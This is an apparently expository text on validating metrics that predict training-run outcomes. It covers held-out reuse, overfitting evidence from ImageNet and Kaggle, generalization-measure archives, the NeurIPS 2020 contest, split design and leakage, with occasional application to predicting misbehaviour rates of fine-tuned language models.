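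The Generic Holdout is the exception, because it works with any test that has a valid p-value, including a shuffling test of a rank correlation. Someone outside the team could keep the outcomes of the held-out runs and tell the team only whether each metric passed or failed. For model E's twelve runs, allowing up to five tries would raise the required rank correlation from 0.59 to about 0.7. This higher threshold controls false passes, but many useful metrics would fail to meet it.

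If the researchers look at the detailed results, the held-out runs become development data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each to a validation set after a round of use. An archive of sixty runs can be split into very few such sets.

### The reply from practice

These bounds allow for the worst possible analyst, and ordinary researchers may overfit to a held-out set much less. Two large studies in 2019 found surprisingly little overfitting from reuse, although *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began the theoretical work, had cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of it.

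In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, gathering 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

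Each extra point of accuracy on the old test sets corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the order of the models hardly changed. If years of tuning on the old test sets had caused the drops in accuracy, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

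Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each hidden test set at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout, while their scores on the private part determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, focusing on 34 that were scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was within two percentage points and as likely to be negative as positive, even though the busiest competition had about 35,000 submissions.

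Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its data randomly, three had a public or private test set of only 90, 100 or 209 cases, and one had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these as examples of adaptive overfitting, since small or badly split test sets produce gaps even without it. They suggested a minimum of about 10,000 test cases.

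*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compared choosing training settings by test score with the recommended practice of choosing them on separate validation data, using 36,000 models trained on five tasks. Choosing by test score inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 images, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with 2,767 examples.

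When the researchers tuned all the models on the test set, the rankings stayed the same on three tasks, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. When they tuned only one model at a time on the test set, that model overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. A laboratory comparing metrics should therefore give each the same number of attempts on the held-out runs. The danger of adaptive reuse is greater than this experiment shows, because the researchers drew the settings at random instead of basing each on earlier scores.

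One explanation for these mild results, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect simulating the Ladder. Evidence from language-model benchmarks suggests that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four benchmarks with five to ten tasks or categories each. They submitted thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one of two language models, and combined the promising ones by majority vote.

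In one version of the attack, the benchmark revealed only new records for the overall score, and the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. The rate rose to 95.2% when the benchmark instead revealed a router's score on each task unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every task and better on one. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. It could matter for safety metrics because a laboratory may want to predict deception, flattery and other misbehaviours separately, and each outcome is another measure on which a metric could rank first.

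### From thousands of test items to dozens of runs

The reassuring results come mostly from large test sets. In Blum and Hardt's attack, the same number of submissions would inflate a score about thirteen times as much on sixty cases as on 10,000. Fregonara and colleagues also found the smallest inflation on their largest dataset. An archive of sixty runs from five base models also looks more like the Kaggle competition with seven people than like ImageNet. That competition had thousands of recordings, but they contained much less information than the same number of independent recordings would.

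Some of the benchmarks may also have been harder to overfit because their questions had many possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting a test set is harder when there are many classes to choose from. A metric that only sorts runs into safe and unsafe lacks this protection.

Stable rankings are less useful for metrics than for image classifiers. The classifiers all worked to some degree, and many differed in accuracy by more than tuning had inflated their scores. If none of the fifty candidate metrics works, there is no true ranking to preserve. A laboratory also needs to know whether its best metric is accurate enough to act on, and reusing the held-out set inflates the measured accuracy of that metric.

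If a program carries out the whole search for a metric, the laboratory can estimate the inflation on its own archive. It can apply the earlier shuffling test for families of runs and repeat the entire search on each shuffle, including every revision made in response to the held-out scores. The results show how high a correlation the search can reach by luck. The laboratory cannot rerun a revision that a researcher thought of after seeing the real results, so a metric developed that way needs a test on runs its developers have never looked at.

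## What archives of thousands of trained networks showed

The largest tests of candidate metrics on finished runs come from image recognition, where researchers can train thousands of small networks. They want to explain why a network that has learned its training images also does well on new ones, and they have proposed dozens of candidate metrics, called generalization measures, that might predict how well. The outcome is the generalization gap, the network's error rate on new data minus its error rate on its training data. A network that misclassifies 1% of its training images and 16% of new ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

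### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) scored about 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks. The measures could use the trained network, its training data and the training process, but not held-out data. The researchers varied seven settings: depth (the number of layers), width (the size of each layer), batch size (the number of images in each training step), learning rate (the size of each step), the optimizer (the rule that computes the step), dropout (how often training switches off parts of the network at random) and weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights). Three values for each setting gave 3^7, or 2,187, networks. The researchers trained this full set five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

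The researchers also removed some easy ways to predict the gap. They trained every network to the same training loss, which measures how badly a network fits the training images. If every network had trained for the same number of steps, some would have fitted the images more closely than others, and the loss itself would have predicted much of the gap. For a similar reason, they left out data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. Networks trained with augmentation fit their training data less closely and have smaller gaps, so a measure could rank networks well just by detecting augmentation. A safety archive has the same weakness if its runs differ in length and longer runs misbehave more, because any metric that grows during training will then seem to predict which runs misbehave.

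### A measure that reflects only depth

Jiang and colleagues scored the measures with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares the runs two at a time. A pair is in the right order if the network with the higher score also has the larger gap:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

In the six-run table near the start, nine pairs are in the right order and six in the wrong order, so τ is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2.

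A measure can have a high τ just by tracking one influential setting. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that ranks networks by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. In their archive, this measure would have a τ of 0.362. About two-thirds of all pairs differ in depth, and that τ implies that the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 77% of them. Only nine of the real measures had a higher τ on CIFAR-10.

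Luck can easily produce such a measure. A measure that depends only on depth takes just three values, and chance puts them in the right order one time in six. If 2,187 networks were independent, by contrast, the best of forty useless measures would typically have a τ of only about 0.03, positive or negative.

To deal with this, Jiang and colleagues calculated a second score, Ψ, from comparisons within each setting:

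1. Choose one setting, such as depth, and put together the networks that are identical in the other six. This gives 729 groups of three.
2. Calculate τ within each group and average the results. This average is ψ for depth.
3. Do the same for the other six settings, and average the seven values of ψ to get Ψ.

Among networks that differed only in depth, the deeper one had the smaller gap about 95% of the time, so the imaginary measure has a ψ of 0.909 for depth. For the other six settings it does no better than chance, and its ψ is close to zero. Its Ψ, the average over all seven settings, should therefore be about 0.909/7, or 0.13. Jiang and colleagues give 0.11.

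The table shows both scores for some of the real measures on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | What it reflects | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth only (imaginary) | The number of layers | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Parameter count | The size of the network | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | How much the layers together can stretch an input | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Path norm | The combined strength of all routes from input to output | 0.37 | 0.31 |
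| Final gradient noise | How much training steps disagree at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Relative sharpness | How small a change to the weights, relative to their size, raises training error to 10% | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with noise added | The answer, blurred by about 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The last row shows that even the true gap, with a little noise added, has a Ψ of only 0.49, because networks that differ in one setting often have nearly the same gap. By that standard, relative sharpness did very well, and its Ψ on SVHN was also 0.52. The spectral bound did worst of the measures in the table. Networks with a higher value usually had a smaller gap in this archive, the opposite of what theory suggests.

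The two scores can have opposite signs. On SVHN, one variant of the spectral measure had a τ of 0.46 and a Ψ of −0.12. It ordered networks of different depths almost perfectly, but its average correlation with the gap was negative for each of the other six settings.

In the invented archive of sixty runs, the base model could have the same role as depth. Suppose a metric only identifies the base model, and every run of a riskier model misbehaves more than every run of a safer one. About 81% of all pairs come from different base models, so τ could reach 0.81. Comparing base models on the same dataset would give a ψ of 1, while comparing datasets on the same base model would give a ψ of zero. The laboratory should report these two numbers separately, because their average of 0.5 would hide that the metric cannot help it choose a dataset.

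Another check is how well the training settings alone predict the outcome. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) does this for metanetworks, networks that take another network's weights as input and predict its accuracy. The baseline ranks wide test networks by how well the same training settings worked at a smaller width, without using the wide networks' weights. A metric that requires access to a model's weights or activations is worth using only if it improves on a baseline like this.

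### Testing for a common cause

A setting such as dropout could affect a measure, which in turn affects the gap. It could also affect the measure and the gap separately, so that they move together although neither influences the other, which statisticians call confounding. Jiang and colleagues tried to rule out confounding with a conditional-independence test, a test of whether the measure still helps predict the gap once certain settings are known.

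The researchers recorded which network in each pair had the higher score and which had the larger gap. They then grouped the pairs by the values of one setting, so that all pairs of a shallow network and a deep one, for example, were in the same group. Within each group they calculated the mutual information, which is how much knowing the order of the scores reduces uncertainty about the order of the gaps. They averaged this over the groups and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. They repeated the calculation for every setting and every combination of two settings, and kept the lowest result. A result near zero means that one or two settings can account for the association.

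The score for parameter count fell from 0.02 to zero, as it should, because depth and width determine parameter count. The spectral bound's score fell from 0.22 to 0.08 when the researchers accounted for depth alone, so much of its information was about depth. The test ignores the direction of a relationship, so a measure that ranks networks backwards can still score well. The score for relative sharpness fell from 0.17 to 0.05, which was still among the highest for any real measure.

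Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that this test accounts for at most two settings at once, so three or more acting together could still produce a misleading association. Accounting for all seven would not help, because there would be no variation left to explain. In the invented archive, accounting for only base model and dataset would leave none, because the runs differ in nothing else.

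### Average or worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues objected mainly to averaging. A measure can have a good Ψ and still be wrong every time for a particular kind of change, and they argue that a theory of generalization should be judged by its weakest part.

They built a new archive of 10,000 runs by training networks with 1,000 combinations of five settings, using ten random seeds for each combination. The settings were learning rate, depth, width, training set size, and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They define an environment as a pair of combinations that differ in only one setting, such as two layers of blocks versus three. Pairing each of the ten runs from one combination with each of the ten from the other gives 100 pairs. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order, and the robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment.

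Researchers tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of trained networks. Every measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong about every pair, so none had a robust sign-error better than a coin flip.

The measures were still of some use. Most of them correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. On SVHN alone, many had low errors in 90% of environments, and the path norm was right in every environment where only depth changed. The worst cases also helped show where the measures failed. For one measure on SVHN, the ten environments where it misjudged a change in depth all involved very wide networks trained at low learning rates on the smallest training set. In a separate test, Dziugaite and colleagues used each measure to predict the size of the gap, and many had a lower worst-case error than a constant guess.

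Some of a measure's apparent failures are only noise. If two networks have nearly equal gaps, a test set of 10,000 images may not show which gap is really larger. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded such pairs, then dropped any environment with too few left. This left only 328 of the 4,000 environments in which width varied. They note that Jiang and colleagues did not filter out this noise, which can distort a measure's score. Misbehaviour rates are noisy too. If a laboratory grades 100 answers per run, rates of 4% and 7% differ by less than one standard error, so a metric should not be penalized for ranking those two runs wrongly.

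The choice between the average and the worst case depends on how the laboratory will use the metric. An average is appropriate if the laboratory will compare many recipes, each mistake wastes only a little computing, and future comparisons will resemble those in the archive. The average should then give each kind of change the weight it will have in practice, but Ψ weights all seven settings equally, including any that the laboratory never intends to change.

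The worst case matters more if one mistake could have very serious consequences, for example if the laboratory would skip other safety checks after a low score. It also matters when nobody knows which changes the next run will involve. For a scientific claim about why networks generalize, one reliable counterexample is informative no matter how well the measure does elsewhere.

But worst-case scores depend heavily on how finely researchers divide the archive. Dziugaite and colleagues pooled all environments with the same change in one setting, such as from two to three blocks, regardless of the other settings. Some measures then had a worst-case error well below 100%, because successes in some environments offset failures in others. At the other extreme, each environment would be a single pair of runs. The invented archive has 450 pairs that differ only in base model or only in dataset. A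 metric that ordered 95% of them correctly would still get about 22 wrong, and because each of those is a whole environment, its worst-case error would be 100%.

A small archive therefore needs larger groups. The laboratory could calculate the correlation within each base model and report the lowest of the five. Even this is a harsh test with twelve runs per model. If the true correlation were 0.5 for all five, the lowest would typically be about 0.17, so a low figure for one model does not prove that the metric fails there. The laboratory can still use the low figure to decide which model's runs to repeat.

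The two studies also had conflicting results for depth. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted its effect well, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance, on average, on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because most of the networks in the first archive used dropout and none in the second did. In both archives, the path norm and some measures of flatness (the opposite of sharpness) did fairly well on average, and spectral measures did badly.

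### When the trend reverses within groups

A correlation across a whole archive can have the opposite sign to the correlation within every group, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose three runs of model A have metric scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and misbehaviour rates of 6%, 4% and 2%. Three runs of model B have scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and rates of 30%, 25% and 20%. The rank correlation over all six runs is 0.54, but within each model it is −1.

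Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern in about 150 networks from a 2020 contest to predict generalization. They examined metrics computed from a network's weights alone. One, the log spectral norm, describes the scale of the weights. Another, alpha, describes their shape. It is the exponent of a curve fitted to the larger eigenvalues of each layer, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A lower value of either metric should mean a better network.

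The clearest reversal was in 54 networks trained on SVHN, divided into four groups by depth. Within each group, networks with a higher alpha tended to have lower accuracy on new data, as predicted, with a τ between −0.25 and −0.87. Across all the networks together, a higher alpha went with higher accuracy. The log spectral norm agreed with theory when Martin and Mahoney pooled the networks, but its τ within the groups was between 0.01 and 0.60, although theory predicted a negative value.

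They argue that the pooled trend and the trend within groups can both be correct, because each applies to a different decision. A laboratory choosing a dataset for a base model it has already picked needs the correlation within that model. If it is choosing between base models, it needs the comparison across them, and the invented archive has only five cases for that. Neither correlation shows what would happen if someone changed the metric directly.

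Martin and Mahoney favour AlphaHat, a metric that multiplies the two and shows no such reversal on the SVHN networks. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks, partly because they had helped develop the theory behind it and had introduced alpha as a standalone metric after a preliminary look at the same contest data. On the contest's other task, AlphaHat had almost no correlation with accuracy in five of the six groups. The groups were also small, with at most 24 networks each.

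Researchers can guard against the paradox by analyzing the data both within groups and pooled. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) does this for pairs of measures, testing them first on networks that share a dataset, architecture and training algorithm, then on pools that mix several sources.

### Measures that change when the network barely does

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if small changes in training greatly alter its value or trend but barely affect the network's performance. One of their main examples is the path norm, which had done fairly well in both earlier archives.

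They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on training sets of increasing size. With SGD with momentum, a common optimizer, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no steady trend. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm rose above 100,000 and then fell by four orders of magnitude. The error on new images hardly differed between the three versions. The path norm also kept changing after the network had classified every training image correctly, rising with Adam and falling with SGD at the same learning rate.

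Zhang and Louis prove that some of this sensitivity is unrelated to what a network has learned. In many modern networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. For such networks, they describe two training schedules that produce exactly the same predictions at every step but weights of very different sizes. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights will differ between the two, even though their generalization gap is the same.

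Other measures change too little when the error rate changes. One from the PAC-Bayes family, which combines the size of the weights with how much random change they tolerate, was much less sensitive to the optimizer. But it had almost the same value for networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the error rates on the three were very different.

To quantify fragility, Zhang and Louis compare runs with nearly equal test error and calculate how much a measure varies among them, beyond the variation due to random seeds. Parameter count scored close to zero, the most stable score possible. Stability is not enough, however, because parameter count cannot change when only the training does, so it can't be used to measure the effect of training. Zhang and Louis recommend also checking whether a measure ranks datasets by difficulty and whether it stabilizes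 once the network has fitted its training data.

Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a measure ought to respond to the optimizer, because different optimizers can lead to different networks. They agree that it should respond when the network's predictions change, but they criticize large changes in the measure when the predictions and the error stay almost the same. A laboratory could run a similar check on a safety metric by comparing archived runs that have nearly equal misbehaviour rates but different learning rates. If the metric varies as much among these runs as it does across the whole archive, a threshold based on it will depend on details of training that have little to do with safety.

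### Outside the settings that researchers varied

Archives like these can show whether a measure rises and falls with the gap as a particular setting changes, but only for settings that were varied. Jiang and colleagues, for example, studied only fairly small convolutional networks (a design for processing images) on two image datasets, and they acknowledge that these don't reflect the models people use in practice.

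In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested generalization measures under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the task does not. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted and perturbed versions of its images. Measures that predicted the gap between training and test performance well on clean images did not reliably predict performance on the altered images. Some that had done poorly on clean images became useful on the altered ones, and sharpness measures were the most reliable across both.

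A measure's reliability also depended on which training setting varied. For one type of network, many measures did no better than chance when the learning rate changed, but much better when weight decay changed. Calibration measures, which compare a network's confidence with its accuracy, averaged a Ψ of 0.36 on corrupted images for that type of network and less than 0.10 for the other two.

Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets. They scored the choices by regret, where 0 means always choosing the network with the smallest gap on the altered images and 1 means always choosing the one with the largest. The best sharpness measure had an average regret of 0.13, compared with 0.39 for choosing at random. Accuracy on clean held-out images, which is far simpler to calculate, had a regret of 0.18, and their uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The comparison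 was exploratory because the researchers had not fixed the training-loss cutoff for including networks in advance.

A small gap is not always desirable, either. A network with error rates of 30% on its training data and 32% on new data has a smaller gap than one with 1% and 16%, but its error rate on new data is twice as high. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences for models that predict properties of molecules and proteins. They trained 48 networks in each repetition of the experiment. Their main measure, which they registered in advance, was based on the size of a network's activations. It correlated with the gap on most tasks, but using it to choose a network did not reliably find the one that performed best on new kinds of data.

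The researchers had expected the measure to be most useful where ordinary validation, which tests networks on held-out data similar to the training data, was least reliable. On one protein task, validation tended slightly to rank better networks lower, and the best networks were wider and trained with larger learning rates than those that scored best in validation. Adding the measure to validation made the choice of networks significantly worse on that task, although it had improved the choice on three others before the researchers removed defective networks from the comparison.

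Those defective networks also explain the measure's most impressive result, which was beating validation in all 20 repetitions on another protein task. Typically, 99.8% of the internal units in the networks it chose were inactive, and these networks gave almost the same answer for every protein. Inactive units have no activations, so the measure gave these networks excellent scores. Their average error was low because the new proteins were so different from the training data that a constant guess was hard to beat, but they could not tell a good protein from a bad one. A safety metric could reward broken models in the same way, since a model that produces only nonsense gives no harmful advice. The coherence check that Domingues and colleagues applied before counting misaligned answers helps protect against this, provided that the laboratory also records how many of each model's answers the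 check excluded.

A metric can also rank networks well but give the wrong values. In one test in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, a metanetwork ranked wide networks well, with a τ of 0.76, but its predictions of their accuracy were worse than using the average for every network. Once the researchers rescaled them, the predictions explained 68% of the variation. A laboratory can tolerate such an error if it only wants to know which of several new runs is riskiest, but not if it plans to stop any run above a fixed score, because a threshold taken from old runs may be wrong for new ones.

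## How to hold out runs so that the test resembles the next run

A held-out test shows only how well a metric predicts runs like the ones held out. If a laboratory's next run will use a new base model, a good result on more runs of the old models is weak evidence that the metric will work on the new one. Researchers should therefore work out how the next run will differ from past runs, and hold out past runs that differ from the rest in the same way.

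### Ways to split the sixty runs

Researchers usually hold out runs at random. Suppose they use 48 of the sixty runs to fit a predictor that combines several activation scores, then test it on the other twelve. A typical held-out run will share its base model with about nine of the 48. Activations differ greatly between base models, so the predictor can learn to identify the base model and output the average misbehaviour rate of those nine runs. If the rates of two runs from the same model have a correlation of 0.7, as assumed earlier, this alone will typically give a correlation of about 0.75 between predicted and actual rates on the held-out runs.

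A predictor that returns each model's average has no average for a new model. Holding out all twelve runs of model E would reveal this problem, because the predictor would give them all nearly the same score.

| Runs held out | In the sixty-run archive | Situation this imitates | Could a metric that only recognises the base model do well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | Any twelve runs | A missing combination of a known model and a known dataset | Yes |
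| Whole settings | All repeats of certain combinations | A new combination, with no earlier run of it to copy | Yes |
| Whole datasets | All five runs on one dataset | New data for a known model | Yes |
| Whole families | All twelve runs of one model | A new base model and known data | No |
| Most recent runs | All runs after a cut-off date | The laboratory's next runs | Only if the recent runs use old models |

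A setting is one full combination of training choices. The archive has one run of each setting, so holding out random settings is the same as holding out random runs. If the laboratory had trained each setting with two random seeds, randomly splitting the runs would often put one run of a setting in the development set and the other in the test set.

Even with a whole dataset held out, a metric can still identify the base model, because the five held-out runs come from five known models. A laboratory that will only fine-tune those five can reasonably use that information, but a list of each model's past average would provide it without the metric.

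If both the model and the data will be new, the researchers could hold out model E and three datasets together. They would develop the metric on 36 runs, test it on three and leave 21 unused. Chen and colleagues had enough models, 17, to use a split of this kind.

Holding out one family tests the metric on only one new model. The researchers can instead hold out each model in turn, redeveloping the predictor each time. An average rank correlation of about 0.26 across the five models would then be two standard errors from zero, whereas with model E alone the correlation would have to be 0.59. The true uncertainty is larger because the five models share the same twelve datasets.

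Holding out the most recent runs comes closest to real use, since new runs often differ from old ones in several ways at once. Everything used in development, including the measured outcomes, must then date from before the cut-off. However, there may be only one or two new base models after the cut-off.

### The 2020 contest

The contest whose networks Martin and Mahoney examined, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2020, tested metrics mainly on datasets that entrants had not seen. Entrants submitted code that took a trained image network and its training data and returned a number meant to be higher for networks with a larger generalization gap. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) reports that there were 550 networks in eight tasks, where each task was a set of networks trained on one dataset with different settings.

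Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, describe three stages:

- **Public:** Entrants could download two tasks, including the results, and work on them freely.
- **Partly visible:** For two more tasks, entrants saw only their scores on a leaderboard. They could submit up to five times a day for twelve weeks, which allowed adaptive reuse.
- **Hidden:** Four further tasks decided the winner. Three used new datasets, of flowers, pets and clothing, and one used CIFAR-10 with altered copies of the images.

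The organisers ranked entries by conditional mutual information, the basis of the conditional-independence test in the previous section. For a pair of networks, let M be which one has the higher measure, G which one has the larger gap, and S the settings that the two share. The score is

100 × [1 − H(G | M, S) / H(G | S)]

for whichever choice of S gives the lowest value. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The score is therefore the percentage of the uncertainty about G that the measure removes.

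*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) illustrates the grouping with eight networks, one for each combination of two learning rates, two batch sizes and two optimizers. Grouping them by learning rate and batch size gives four pairs, each differing only in optimizer. Comparing networks only within these pairs prevents a measure from scoring well just because it tracks the learning rate or batch size.

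Useful measures can have low scores. If the two networks in a pair are equally likely to have the larger gap, H(G | S) is 1 bit. A measure that orders 75% of pairs correctly leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so it scores 19. A measure that orders 60% correctly scores 3, and one that orders 90% correctly scores 53.

### How the leading entries changed between stages

*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry. It multiplied a measure of how tightly images of the same class cluster inside the network, relative to the distance between classes, by a measure of how often the network misclassified blends of two training images from the same class. The paper's other two measures were based on the margin, which is the distance from an image to the point where the network would change its answer.

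The fifth-placed team did best with a measure of how much random noise grows as it passes through a network's layers (Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2020, *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*). The table shows average scores for three measures from each team.

| Team | Measure | Public | Partly visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Clustering × blending | 16.0 | 23.9 | 22.9 |
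| First | Margin on altered images | 25.2 | 35.0 | 9.3 |
| First | Margin on blended images | 24.2 | 38.9 | 13.9 |
| Fifth | Noise through the layers | 2.7 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Fifth | Margin combined with sensitivity | 2.8 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | Margin across all layers | 12.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

For both teams, the measure that did best on the hidden tasks had been the weakest of these three in both earlier stages. Natekar and Sharma's best score fell by 41%, from 38.9 on the partly visible tasks to 22.9 on the hidden ones. If they had entered only the measure that ranked highest on the leaderboard, they would have scored 13.9. The tasks differed in difficulty, which could explain a general drop in scores but not the change in the measures' ranking.

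The winning measure's lead over the team's other entries also came largely from one dataset. On the flowers task, it scored 44.0, while the margin on blended images scored 11.5. On the other three hidden tasks, they averaged 15.9 and 14.7, respectively. Four tasks are too few to establish which measure is better in general, even though they contain hundreds of comparisons between networks.

Researchers can easily tailor a measure to tasks they can see. Natekar and Sharma, for example, raised the clustering measure's score on the public CIFAR-10 task from 1.8 to 25.2 by choosing a layer that suited those networks. For networks of unknown design, they used the first layer instead.

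The organisers later published the hidden tasks, so researchers can now use them, but no longer as a blind test. Mouton and colleagues avoided tuning their new margin measure on those four tasks. But outsiders cannot verify that kind of restraint, and anyone can see from the published scores which ideas worked there, so another blind test would need new networks.

### Predicting a run from its first five epochs

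Random splits can make results look much better. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image networks for up to 15 epochs (passes through the training data). They predicted each run's final accuracy from its training settings and its first five epochs. The runs covered three network designs on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

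Before developing any predictor, they set aside 20% of the settings for each combination of design and dataset and used these only for the final evaluation. They measured success by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's squared errors to those of always guessing the average. On the held-out runs, R² was between 0.92 and 0.99 for the six combinations. After one epoch, it was between 0.84 and 0.97.

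These figures apply to another run from the same sweep of settings. The researchers had deliberately sampled many settings near the boundary between success and failure, so some frozen runs probably had settings close to those of runs in the development data. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the test easier.

They also tested whether two signals from inside the network improve predictions based on the loss and training accuracy curves. The signals were how consistently different batches of images pushed the weights in the same direction and how much the weights had grown. Adding both to the curves raised R² by 0.060 for one combination but by only 0.005 for another.

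All six confidence intervals for these gains excluded zero, but they may be too narrow. The researchers averaged results over ten overlapping splits and adjusted for the overlap with a standard correction, but the formula they printed leaves out the number of splits. If they used that formula, the correct intervals would be about 1.8 times as wide, and two of the six would include zero.

The training settings, which were available before training, reduced the error more than the internal signals did. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, adding the settings to the curves reduced the average error by about 3.5 percentage points, from about 7.5 to 4.0. Adding the internal signals instead reduced it by 2.6 points.

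Results on new designs and datasets varied widely. When a predictor trained on one of the two convolutional designs was applied to the other without retraining, its predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.89 with actual accuracy. When a predictor trained on ResNet-18 was applied to a multilayer perceptron, a simpler design not specialised for images, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was only 0.60.

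When the researchers applied the ResNet-18 predictor from CIFAR-10 to Fashion-MNIST, its average error was 31.3 points, compared with 3.8 for a predictor developed on Fashion-MNIST. They attribute the larger error mainly to the higher accuracies on Fashion-MNIST and argue that the order of runs carried over better, but for this pair the rank correlation was also much lower, at 0.52 instead of 0.96. The frozen 20% could not have revealed this because it contained only familiar designs and datasets.

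### Missing results and new models

The sixty-run archive can be arranged as a table with a row for each of the five base models and a column for each of the twelve datasets. Holding out random runs leaves scattered cells empty, while a new base model adds an empty row. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tests both situations on a larger table of published scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, in which only 23% of the cells are filled.

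BenchPress fills in missing scores by assuming that a few numbers can summarise each model and each benchmark. It estimates an average level for each, plus two further numbers that capture which models do unusually well on which benchmarks, and combines these to predict the missing scores. With half of each model's scores hidden, which left about fifteen for the average model, the median error was 4.6 points.

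To imitate a new release, they took 27 models and predicted each one's scores using only models released before it. When the method was also given one of the new model's own scores, the median error was 9.2 points, twice that of the first test. Some of the increase must come from having fewer known scores, not from the model being new. But a laboratory with a new base model has both problems, and before the first fine-tuning run it has no results for that model.

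The median error fell to 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten, but these figures are too low because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has thirty scores and the method is given ten, a third of the errors are zero by definition, and the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the twenty scores the method had to predict.

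### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a metric benefits during development or testing from information it would not have in real use. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan distinguish three main kinds: development and test data that are poorly separated, information that the metric should not use, and test data that do not represent the cases of interest.

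Held-out runs are not truly separate if researchers use all sixty misbehaviour rates to choose a layer before splitting the archive. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note a similar limitation in one of their results. They found five benchmarks that predicted the rest of a model's scores to within 3.9 points, but they chose the five using the same table. Duplicates can also put the same run on both sides of the split. Naik and colleagues found 200 runs that appeared in two overlapping exports of their data, often with slightly different measurements, and removed one export.

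Information that a metric should not use often comes from after the time of the prediction. For example, a metric meant to give a warning halfway through training cannot use the final checkpoint. Naik and colleagues applied this rule strictly. For predictions after one epoch, they left out a signal that they first measured in the second, and they excluded runs that had already failed by the time of the prediction. Subtracting a base model's average score from the score of each of its runs also breaks the rule, though less obviously, because that average would not exist for the first run of a new model.

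Language models can also leak information from memory. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden benchmark scores from the scores of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it saw the real names of models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it did not. The names may have helped it apply legitimate general knowledge, but they may also have helped it recall published scores. Safety forecasters that use a language model to read training data have the same weakness if that model has already seen the results of the experiments being forecast.

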